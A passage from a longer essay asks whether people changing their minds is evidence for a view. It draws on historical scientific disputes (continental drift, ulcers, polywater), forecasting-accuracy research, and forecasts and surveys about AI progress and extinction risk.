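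An adviser that is wrong half the time lets us separate persuasiveness from truth. Suppose judges accept its answer 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The adviser is persuasive, but the judges are right only half the time, and their acceptance is no evidence for the answer. Now suppose they accept it 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. The adviser persuades them just as often overall, but they are right 60 per cent of the time, and their acceptance is weak evidence for the answer, with a likelihood ratio of 80 to 60, or about 1.3.

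Debate helped people assess the claims, as the title reports. This makes sense because listeners who hear both sides don't have to think of the objections alone. It is also a reason to give more weight to a change of mind after a real debate than after a lecture. But debaters can produce evidence on the spot about COVID-19 and climate claims, and they have much less for forecasts about 2100.

Nobody can score the Harvard audience in this way yet. But a similar audience could hear equally skilled speakers defend true and false answers to technical questions that researchers have settled. If newcomers moved 12 points towards the false answers too, the same movement on AI would be no evidence about the risk.

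## How whole fields changed their minds

Many old scientific disputes now have accepted answers, so an onlooker can pick a date when a question was still open, see which way researchers were converting, and check whether they were moving toward the answer that was later accepted. This is worth doing only if researchers do change their minds, and the physicist Max Planck thought they seldom did.

### Planck's principle

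Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows the idea, not because the opponents are convinced. People usually shorten this to "science progresses one funeral at a time", and sociologists call it Planck's principle. Darwin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, both quoted in Nintil's *age and science*, had earlier expected older colleagues to resist and put their hopes in the young.

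If Planck was right, nearly all change in a field comes from new scientists replacing old ones. There would be too few converts to count, and a holdout's refusal to convert would not be evidence about who is right. Simulations such as the one in *Social Effects in Science* (2009) show that the retirement of stubborn scientists can help a better theory win, but they don't show that theories usually win this way.

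Planck was thinking of the reception of his own early work on thermodynamics, which is a poor example. Only about ten years passed between his first failed attempts to get a hearing for the work and its general acceptance. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was just five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win physicists over, was fourteen years older.

The speed of a change in opinion is a simple test of the principle, because turnover is slow. Suppose careers last 40 years and a field stays the same size, so that a quarter of its members leave in ten years. If 10 per cent of members accept a theory at the start, every newcomer accepts it and no existing member converts, support will reach 32.5 per cent after a decade and 90 per cent after about 36 years. If the field instead doubles in size over the first decade, support will reach 66 per cent by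 the end of that decade. A field that goes from general rejection to near-unanimity within ten years must therefore contain many converts.

Several famous shifts took about a dozen years or less. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook material in a dozen years, and that chemists accepted Lavoisier's theory of burning within a few years after he completed it. Joseph Priestley was an exception, and defended the rival phlogiston theory until he died.

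### The age of the converts

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested the principle on British scientists' responses to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The great majority had accepted evolution by 1869, and how quickly they accepted it was unrelated to their age. The few who had not accepted it by then were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had. Hektoen International describes a study that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution.

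Most elderly scientists had accepted evolution by 1869, so an onlooker then would have had only slight reason to attribute an elderly scientist's refusal to age. Counting converts in the 1860s would also have given the right answer, at least on whether species had evolved. The count would have been less reliable on natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how they evolved. Many biologists who accepted evolution doubted natural selection, and these doubts were widespread around 1900, decades before natural selection became the standard view.

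In geology, Peter Messeri (1988) found that the link between seniority and accepting a new theory changed over time. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to assume in their work that continents and the sea floor move. Most of the profession rejected this idea until 1966. The few who had adopted it by 1963 had been in the profession an average of 19 years longer than those who had not, and for those who adopted it in 1964 the difference was 23 years. The gap narrowed once opinion began to shift in 1966, and then reversed, so that adopters were the less senior group.

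Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory is risky, but less so for senior scientists. Once the theory is respectable, younger scientists have less to lose by adopting it and less invested in the alternative. Lavoisier's theory seems to have spread in a similar way. Its first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men, and younger chemists became noticeably more receptive only after 1785.

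Early converts are more interesting than late ones, though not always more independent. Lavoisier's first converts had close ties to him, so some may have been following a friend. Messeri's group of early converts was small, so its average age is uncertain.

Young researchers may still be the first to use a new idea. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* examined the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas, especially when a young first author worked with an experienced last author. But a researcher can try out an idea without believing it, and someone who starts a career with the new idea has no old view to give up.

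### What happened when leading scientists died

The best-known modern evidence for Planck's principle comes from scientists' deaths. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 scientists, out of 12,935 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

They defined the small fields around these stars with an algorithm that groups papers by subject matter and ignores who wrote or cited them. This gave 3,076 subfields. They then compared the change in these subfields' output after the star's death with the change over the same period in 31,142 subfields around similar stars who were still alive. The comparison removes the effect of trends that would have occurred anyway, such as a topic going out of fashion.

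After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had accounted for only about 11 per cent of the activity, so the two changes imply a rise of roughly 5 per cent in total papers. The direct estimate for all papers was a rise of 5.2 per cent, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

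The new papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and mostly did not cite the star.

Few of the stars had held positions that let them keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist was enough to deter outsiders. More outsiders entered the field when the dead star had been especially eminent, and fewer seem to have done so when the star's collaborators held influential positions.

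Azoulay and colleagues think their results support Planck. The results do support *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which attributes resistance more to established scientists' position and influence than to their age. But they don't show that the stars' opponents were right, or that anyone changed their mind. Collaborators may have published less because they had lost a partner, and the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn what researchers in the subfield believed. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. The effect was small and uncertain when older stars died, which is the opposite of what we would expect if scientific change depended on the oldest scientists dying.

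The study is about who enters a field, which affects any count of opinions within it. If people who disagree with a star choose other topics, the count leaves them out. The subfield then looks more united than the wider profession is, and the star's death can change the subfield's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind.

### The same philosophers eleven years later

Surveys can directly show whether researchers changed their minds or were replaced by others with different views, but only if they ask the same people twice. In the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers, the share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, rose from about 56 per cent in 2009 to about 62 per cent in 2020. Support for atheism fell from about 73 to 67 per cent over the same period. These totals alone are not enough to conclude that individual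 philosophers were becoming moral realists or losing confidence in atheism.

However, the 2020 survey invited philosophers from many more departments than the 2009 survey, which concentrated on 99 leading ones. The wider invitation could explain some or all of either change. Comparing the same departments in both years removes most of this problem, and comparing the same people also removes the effect of turnover.

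When conversion and turnover happen together, tracking the people who stayed shows how much each contributed. Suppose support for a view in a philosophy department of 100 rises from 50 people to 56, while among the 60 who stayed throughout it rises from 30 to 32. Conversion then accounts for two of the six extra supporters and turnover for four.

In the real surveys, the two comparisons gave opposite results on a priori knowledge. Support rose across departments but fell slightly among philosophers who answered twice. Unless the people who answered twice were unusual, newcomers must have produced the rise. Someone who assumed that the overall trend came from philosophers changing their minds would have got the direction of those changes wrong. Nobody can yet say which direction was better, because philosophers have no agreed answer on the question. Judging that requires disputes that evidence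 has since settled.

### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born* recounts that Rollin Chamberlin dismissed the idea as "foot-loose" at a meeting of petroleum geologists in New York in 1926. Afterward, the question seemed closed in North America.

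Opinion on continental drift varied by place. According to Works in Progress' *on the origin of continents*, some European scientists kept investigating drift, and a larger fraction of earth scientists in Europe's colonies and former colonies supported it. The historian Henry Frankel attributes the difference to local geology. Signs of a vast ice age across the southern continents were hard to explain if the continents had never moved, but few North American geologists worked on them, as NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes. An onlooker might have judged the question better by looking to the geologists who had studied the most relevant rocks than by counting the scientists on each side.

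That advice was harder to follow than it sounds, because both sides claimed the relevant evidence. In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote that almost all palaeontologists thought fossils counted against drift, while drift's supporters insisted that fossils supported it. The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) quotes Simpson, who thought it almost unique in the history of science for people without special competence to reject the verdict of those who had it. A novice who applied Goldman's tests of numbers and credentials would have wrongly agreed with Simpson.

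The sceptics were right that Wegener could not give a workable account of what moved the continents. He supposed that they ploughed through the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics the earth's surface consists of large plates that carry both the continents and the sea floor. Someone who put a low probability on Wegener's full theory in 1943 was reasoning well, but it was a mistake to be almost as sure that continents had not moved.

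In the 1950s, British studies of ancient magnetism in rocks revived interest in continental drift. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and separately Lawrence Morley, proposed that new sea floor records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it forms. Because the field reverses from time to time, a spreading sea floor should carry magnetic stripes. Maurice Ewing's group at the Lamont observatory in New York at first thought the magnetic data were unreliable. They changed their minds in 1966 and 1967, as evidence from magnetism, marine geology and earthquakes all came to support sea-floor spreading.

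These earth scientists' conversion to plate tectonics was stronger evidence than most conversions, because they had opposed the theory, understood the measurements, and collected much of the data themselves. By the early 1970s the great majority of earth scientists agreed with them. When Matthew Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists in 1977, most accepted plate tectonics, although a single survey taken afterward can't show how many had once rejected it.

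The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, himself a convert, recalls in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that geologists adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it. He says they put a few major observations that seemed to contradict it on the "back burner". According to NCSE, some sceptics accepted plate tectonics for the last 200 million years, where the ocean floor provided precise data, while still doubting it for earlier periods. Anyone counting converts would have to class these sceptics as either converted or unconverted.

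Someone who judged whether continents move by counting converts would have been wrong for most of the 55 years after Wegener's proposal. In 1943 they would have concluded that drift was almost certainly false, but by the end of 1967 the count would have favoured moving continents.

### The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

Doctors had considered a bacterial cause of ulcers long before they accepted one. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no such bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that did not show the bacteria well. Most researchers lost interest, and for the next three decades they explained ulcers mainly by excess acid and stress. A large negative study was a respectable reason to change their minds, but it moved opinion away from the truth.

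In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren began to see curved bacteria in silver-stained stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall then examined 100 patients, and in 1984 they reported finding the bacteria in all 13 of those with duodenal ulcers. This was strong evidence of a link, but not of a cause, because bacteria might settle in tissue that something else had damaged. The same year Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. His stomach became inflamed, but he did not develop an ulcer, so a sceptic could still reasonably doubt that the bacteria caused ulcers.

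Treatment trials gave sceptics better reasons to change their minds. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, 92 per cent of duodenal ulcers healed in patients whose infection cleared, against 61 per cent in patients whose infection persisted. Within a year, ulcers came back in 21 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second. Further trials followed, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

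A count of converts in 1984 would have favoured the wrong side. Suppose two of 90 ulcer specialists converted that year and, as in the earlier example of 90 opponents, each had a 10 per cent chance of converting if the theory was true and a 5 per cent chance if it was false. The two conversions and 88 non-conversions together would then count against the bacterial theory by about 29 to 1. The calculation fails because those rates don't fit 1984. Specialists had not yet seen good evidence that killing the bacteria cured ulcers, and without it a true theory may attract hardly more converts than a false one. They had that evidence by 1994, and a count then would have favoured the right side.

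Kimball Atwood (2004), in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?*, argued that medical researchers took the idea seriously and accepted it about as fast as the evidence allowed, and that the common story of a stubborn profession persecuting two outsiders is a myth. The dates mostly support him. Ten years from the first full report to an official recommendation is not long when each trial has to follow patients for a year or more. The thirty years after Palmer's study are harder to excuse, because few people checked his result.

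### Polywater

In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin condensed water vapour in very fine glass tubes and obtained a liquid that was thicker and denser than water, boiled at a higher temperature and froze at a lower one. Boris Deryagin, a distinguished chemist in Moscow, took over the research. After he described the liquid in England in 1966, British and American laboratories began making it too.

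In 1969 Ellis Lippincott and colleagues reported that a liquid known as anomalous water absorbed infrared light in a pattern that didn't match any known substance. They concluded that water molecules had joined into a new, stable form, which they called polywater. In 1970 the theoretical chemists Leland Allen and Peter Kollman published calculations that seemed to explain how polywater could exist.

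Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto found that polywater samples contained large amounts of impurities, and Rousseau showed that polywater's spectrum closely resembled that of human sweat. Allen and Kollman published new calculations in 1971 that counted against polywater. In 1973 Deryagin himself conceded that impurities explained the liquid's properties.

Many chemists had always doubted polywater, but in late 1969 the visible shift in opinion was towards it. If nine of 90 researchers had converted that year, the rates in the ulcer example would have favoured polywater by about 6 to 1. By 1973 the shift had reversed, and a count of conversions would have correctly favoured the sceptics.

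| Dispute | Date | What a count of converts favoured | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1943 | Fixed continents | No |
| | 1967 | Moving continents | Yes |
| Stomach ulcers | 1984 | Acid and stress | No |
| | 1994 | Bacteria | Yes |
| Polywater | 1969 | A new form of water | No |
| | 1973 | Contamination | Yes |

The number of independent kinds of evidence was a better guide to whether polywater and plate tectonics were right than the speed of the shift or the standing of the converts. Opinion moved towards polywater within about three years and towards plate tectonics almost as quickly, and both attracted able researchers, so neither speed nor standing would have shown an onlooker in time that polywater was a mistake. By 1967, magnetism, marine geology and earthquakes all pointed to moving plates, and a single error could not easily have produced all three results.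 Polywater's strange boiling point, density and spectrum looked like separate findings, but researchers had measured them on tiny samples made in much the same way, and contamination could explain them all. By Barnett's rule about predictable agreement, the laboratories' results together counted for little more than one result.

Polywater also goes against Planck's principle. Deryagin gave up his claim to have discovered it, even though he was over 70 and had staked much of his reputation on it. Other chemists could test the samples directly, which helped because the question did not depend on weighing large bodies of conflicting evidence.

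### Dating agreement from citations

Choosing dates for a comparison like this requires a way to tell when a field was divided. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman's *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010) uses citation patterns. When researchers disagree, papers tend to cite others in the same camp. As agreement forms, the divisions between camps matter less to the citation network as a whole.

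Their measure is based on modularity, which is how far citations stay within groups beyond what chance would produce. For each group,

contribution = share of all links that fall inside the group − (group's share of all link ends)²

and the modularity is the sum over the groups. Suppose a dispute has 100 citation links, with 45 inside camp A, 45 inside camp B and 10 between them. Each camp has half of the link ends, so each contributes 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and the modularity is 0.40. If 25 links fall inside each camp and 50 between them, each camp contributes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so knowing a paper's camp no longer helps to predict what it cites. A computer finds the groups from the links alone, without anyone having to read the papers. Shwed and Bearman then adjusted the figure for the size of the network and followed it over time.

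Researchers tried the method on questions that now have accepted answers, including whether smoking or coffee causes cancer, and then on questions the public still disputed, including whether vaccines cause autism. Divisions declined as consensus formed. In some debates, researchers settled the question and moved on to finer ones, while in others they kept returning to much the same question.

This is a better use of citations than counting them, and it can date agreement without relying on anyone's memory. But it doesn't identify which side won or show that the winner was right. A united network might mean that the evidence convinced everybody, or that the dissenters left. Potential critics may also have stayed out of the field while its leader was alive, as the study of star scientists' deaths suggests.

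### Why histories flatter the converts

The six judgements in the table are not a fair test of how often conversions favour the correct view. Continental drift, ulcers and polywater are famous because opinion reversed, so an early count was bound to do badly. Most histories of science have the opposite bias and make converts look wiser than they were.

Suppose 200 new theories each attract a rush of early converts, and 50 of the theories are true. Historians and textbook writers later describe 40 of the true ones and five of the false ones, leaving out the converts to the other 145 false theories. A reader will find that the converts were right in 40 cases out of 45, or 89 per cent, when the real figure was 25 per cent.

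The same process produces the romantic view of holdouts. The physicist James Trefil describes people who complain that scientists are closed-minded and tell the story of a lone genius whom the establishment ignored, usually Galileo or Wegener, to imply that they are being treated the same way. Nobody tells the stories of the far more numerous lone thinkers who were ignored and were wrong.

Historians who judge a past dispute by today's consensus make the last wave of converts right by definition, since those conversions created the consensus. Pellegrini (2019) criticises explaining the drift debate by what later proved true or successful, because this ignores the social side of how a theory becomes established. The objection need not cast doubt on plate tectonics. Since the 1980s, instruments have measured the continents moving by a few centimetres a year, so we can check the views of the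 1967 converts against measurements as well as opinions, which is a check many disputes never get.

The choice of starting date also matters. A history of plate tectonics that begins in 1963 shows researchers converting to the correct view, while one that begins in 1912 also includes decades in which most of the profession didn't change its view or moved further from the truth. As Dana's test showed, a historian who already knows the answer should expect even careful people to move towards it on average.

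An unbiased sample would have to start before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could pick a year, say 1990, and use review articles and conference programmes from the time to list every dispute in several fields, including those that later became obscure. For each dispute, they would record who held which view and when, and compare the rates at which the two sides lost members over the next five years. The people coding the records should not know how the dispute ended. Other people, who had not seen the counts, would then decide the outcomes from later experiments or working technology. Disputes with no clear outcome would stay in the sample as unresolved.

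If the side that was keeping its members better turned out to be right 65 per cent of the time, such a study would need about 85 settled disputes to have an 80 per cent chance of telling this apart from a coin toss. If half the disputes on the list were still open, researchers would have to start with about 170. They would also need to report the results separately for disputes in which decisive evidence arrived during the five years and disputes in which it didn't. In all three cases in the table, the count of converts became reliable only after that evidence had appeared, when an onlooker could have asked about the evidence instead.

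## Whether better updaters are more often right

An onlooker could ignore changes of mind and ask only which side's forecasts have come true, which would avoid the problem of when to count converts. Goldman treats an expert's past record as one of five kinds of evidence, but under this approach it overrides the other four.

### The case for counting only outcomes

Scoring a forecast requires only the stated probability and the outcome. This avoids most of the guesswork involved in judging what a researcher's change of mind shows, since an observer would have to guess how often researchers abandon true and false theories, and who was following whom.

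The usual measure is the Brier score. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, use this version for yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that proved correct. The best score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.5. Suppose Anna gave each of 100 claims a probability of 0.7, and 70 were true. She scores 0.18 on each true claim and 0.98 on each false one, an average of 0.42. Ben gave them all 0.9, so he scores 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.50. Because he was overconfident, he does no better than someone who said 0.5 every time. Exaggerating also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believed 0.7 but said 0.9 would expect to score 0.50 instead of 0.42.

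A good change of mind improves a forecaster's score, so an onlooker doesn't need to reward it separately. Suppose a question stays open for 90 days, the event happens, and the final score is the average of the daily scores, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.2 for 60 days and then switches to 0.9 scores 0.86, while one who says 0.6 throughout scores 0.32. If the first forecaster had switched after ten days, their score would have been 0.16, better than the second's.

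Scoring can also reveal that a person updates coherently from a bad starting point, which the movement test mostly can't do. Accuracy is also fairly consistent across questions. When Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves, accuracy on one half correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the other.

Few researchers have a long record of scored forecasts, and in many disputes the outcome is decades away. An onlooker would therefore want to know whether the way people update indicates how accurate they will be.

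### Experts whose forecasts failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock called experts hedgehogs if they explained events through one big idea, and foxes if they drew on many. Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

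Tetlock also examined how the experts responded when a forecast failed. They had estimated beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Tetlock could use these estimates and Bayes's theorem to calculate how much they should change their minds. When events surprised them, foxes made about 59 per cent of the required change and hedgehogs only 19 per cent, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Some experts even moved in the wrong direction. If their confidence should have fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, the average fox would have stopped at about 56 and the average hedgehog at about 72. Experts protested, for example, that they were wrong only about the timing, or that the event they predicted had very nearly happened.

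So the experts who conceded more after a failure were also the better forecasters. But foxes and hedgehogs differ in their whole way of thinking, so comparing them can't show that conceding mistakes makes foxes more accurate. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* also notes that formal statistical models beat both groups, and someone looking for open-minded experts would have overlooked those models.

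### Small steps and frequent ones

Atanasov and colleagues had much better data on individuals, from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped to lead. Between 2011 and 2015, the team's recruits forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the team won. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. The researchers measured how people updated on half of their questions and how accurate they were on the other half, to keep luck on the same questions from affecting both measures.

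They looked at how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same forecast. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. The table divides people at the median for frequency and size.

| How they updated | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
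| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Each Brier score is the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus 0.583 for the difficulty of the questions. About 85 per cent of the gap between the best and worst groups comes from discrimination, meaning that the best group was better at telling which events would happen. The best group was also more cautious where caution was right.

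The effects of frequency and size were moderate when the researchers separated them. A typical untrained forecaster scored 0.36. One who changed their forecasts by 10 points at a time instead of 20 would be expected to score 0.33, and so would one who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse, though this result was less consistent than the others.

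If the measures follow bell curves, these correlations imply that choosing the forecaster with the better past scores would identify the better of two forecasters about 77 per cent of the time. Choosing the one who made smaller changes would succeed 65 per cent of the time, and choosing the one who updated more often 60 per cent. Choosing the one who less often re-entered an old forecast would be hardly better than tossing a coin. Once the researchers took past accuracy into account, the effect of the size of changes shrank by about three quarters and the effect of updating frequency by about half. This supports the outcomes-only view where a long record exists, and suggests that updating patterns are mainly useful while a forecaster's record is still short.

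The people who made large, infrequent changes to their forecasts were the least accurate group, and a conversion is usually a change of this kind. Small changes were a sign that a person's first forecast had been good. Suppose two people forecast an event that happens, and one moves from 0.80 to 0.90 while the other moves from 0.20 to 0.90. The second person changed their mind far more, but the first was closer to the truth for most of the time.

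There are good reasons not to apply this directly to science. In 73 per cent of the questions that the researchers could classify by outcome and timing, the event had a deadline and the status quo continued. Such questions suit people who lower their forecasts a little at a time, like the volcano forecaster. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes and accuracy was about a third as strong and too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though only 165 people had answered enough of them. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold where information arrives in a few large pieces, as in clinical drug trials. The trials showing that antibiotics could cure ulcers were evidence of this kind, and a gastroenterologist who changed their view only a little after them would have updated badly.

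### Effort, skill and an hour of training

Frequent updaters logged in more often, opened more news articles and attempted more questions. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Their first forecasts were no better than other people's, but their last ones were much better, as we would expect if they were gathering information along the way.

People who made small changes scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning but did not appear to work harder. Their advantage over other forecasters was greatest at the start of a question. So small changes seem to reflect mostly skill, and frequent updating mostly effort. If so, telling less able forecasters to make smaller changes would not help them.

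Atanasov and colleagues recalculated forecasters' scores as if each change to a forecast had been larger or smaller. Making the changes 30 per cent smaller worsened final scores by up to 4 per cent. Making them 20 to 30 per cent larger improved the scores, but only by 0.3 per cent. This is compatible with the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among forecasters, because someone who starts with a bad forecast has to change it a lot to correct it.

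The best evidence about causes comes from an experiment in which the project gave about half the forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in how to use the frequency of similar past events, combine sources and respond to news. The trained forecasters scored about 8 to 10 per cent better than the others, and their changes to forecasts were 12 per cent smaller. They also updated 15 per cent more often, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers concluded in Scientific American that people can learn belief-updating techniques.

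They estimated that smaller changes accounted for 29 per cent of the training's effect on accuracy. That estimate assumes that nothing else the training altered affected both the size of people's changes and their accuracy, which is hard to defend. Someone who learns to begin with the frequency of similar past events will make better first forecasts, and so will both score better and have less to correct. The experiment shows that training improves forecasts, but not that making smaller changes does.

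### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 172 questions, and in September 2025 the institute scored the 38 whose outcomes were known. Four of the 38 were about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group of forecasters had given to what happened. The first three results are scores on standard tests of language models, and the last is a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025.

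| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The same advances in language models drove all four results, so the results clearly weren't independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters', as if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

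Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Expecting little change made forecasts less accurate for AI but more accurate for climate technology, so neither group's general attitude to change was right in both areas.

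Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

Luck also has a large effect on scores when there are only 38 questions. Suppose each of 38 independent events has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 70 per cent every time has only about a three in four chance of outscoring one who always says 60 per cent. Luck matters even more when the outcomes depend on each other, as they did for the AI questions.

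### One year of AI forecasts

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest, the publication that ran it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
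|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
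| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on three of the five tests but badly underestimated revenue. They did better on AI tests than the 2022 participants had, but this doesn't show that anyone had learnt from earlier mistakes, because they were different people and were forecasting about one year ahead instead of three.

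The mathematics question shows that a large update can be right. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. The median forecast went from about 30 per cent too low before the announcement to about 10 per cent too high after it. Epoch AI calls this slight over-updating, but the median still ended much closer to the outcome.

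Some people also gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer. For the software test, 87 per cent of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58 per cent did. One unexpected year of sales was enough to make many of the revenue ranges wrong at once, so these results are not enough to show that people were well calibrated on tests and overconfident about money.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can also agree about the scores and still expect very different futures. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner. They differ partly over how much a high test score shows about progress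 towards it, and a correct forecast of the score can't settle that.

### What near questions say about distant ones

The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well also agree with each other about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that accuracy feedback is slow in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so knowing that someone did well on those questions is almost no help in guessing whether they are worried. If the most accurate participants had mostly given low probabilities of extinction, the optimists would have had a strong argument.

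The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters and also saw more danger, but someone can be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the danger. The AI results alone therefore don't show who is right about the danger. Suppose a superforecaster thinks results this good had a 15 per cent chance if AI will cause extinction by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a credence in extinction of 0.38 per cent should rise only to 0.57 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about AI tests and reasonably change their estimate of the risk very little. But they should be less sure of their other forecasts about how fast AI will improve, and of any estimate of the risk that depends on slow progress.

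A question that will be answered soon can help settle one about the distant future only if the two sides give clearly different probabilities for its answer, and if their reasons for differing also divide them on the distant question. Few questions meet both conditions. Judging people only by how their forecasts turned out works well for a weather forecaster, whose next forecast is much like the last hundred. It helps much less with a claim about 2100, because nobody has a record of similar forecasts.

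The tournament's next questions can be scored in 2030, which will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters only weakly, because they gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the experts gave it 91 per cent.

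## Expert opinion on artificial intelligence as an unsettled case

Nobody yet knows whether the people who expect AI to be dangerous are right, but opinions in this dispute are better recorded than in most. The records include repeated surveys, a panel that answers some questions twice, and a long list of people who have publicly changed their minds. Commentators on these records often treat how soon machines will match people and how dangerous that would be as a single question, but a researcher can change their mind about the date without changing their view of the danger.

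### A date 13 years closer

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. Many of the questions came from a 2016 survey. They asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

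| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
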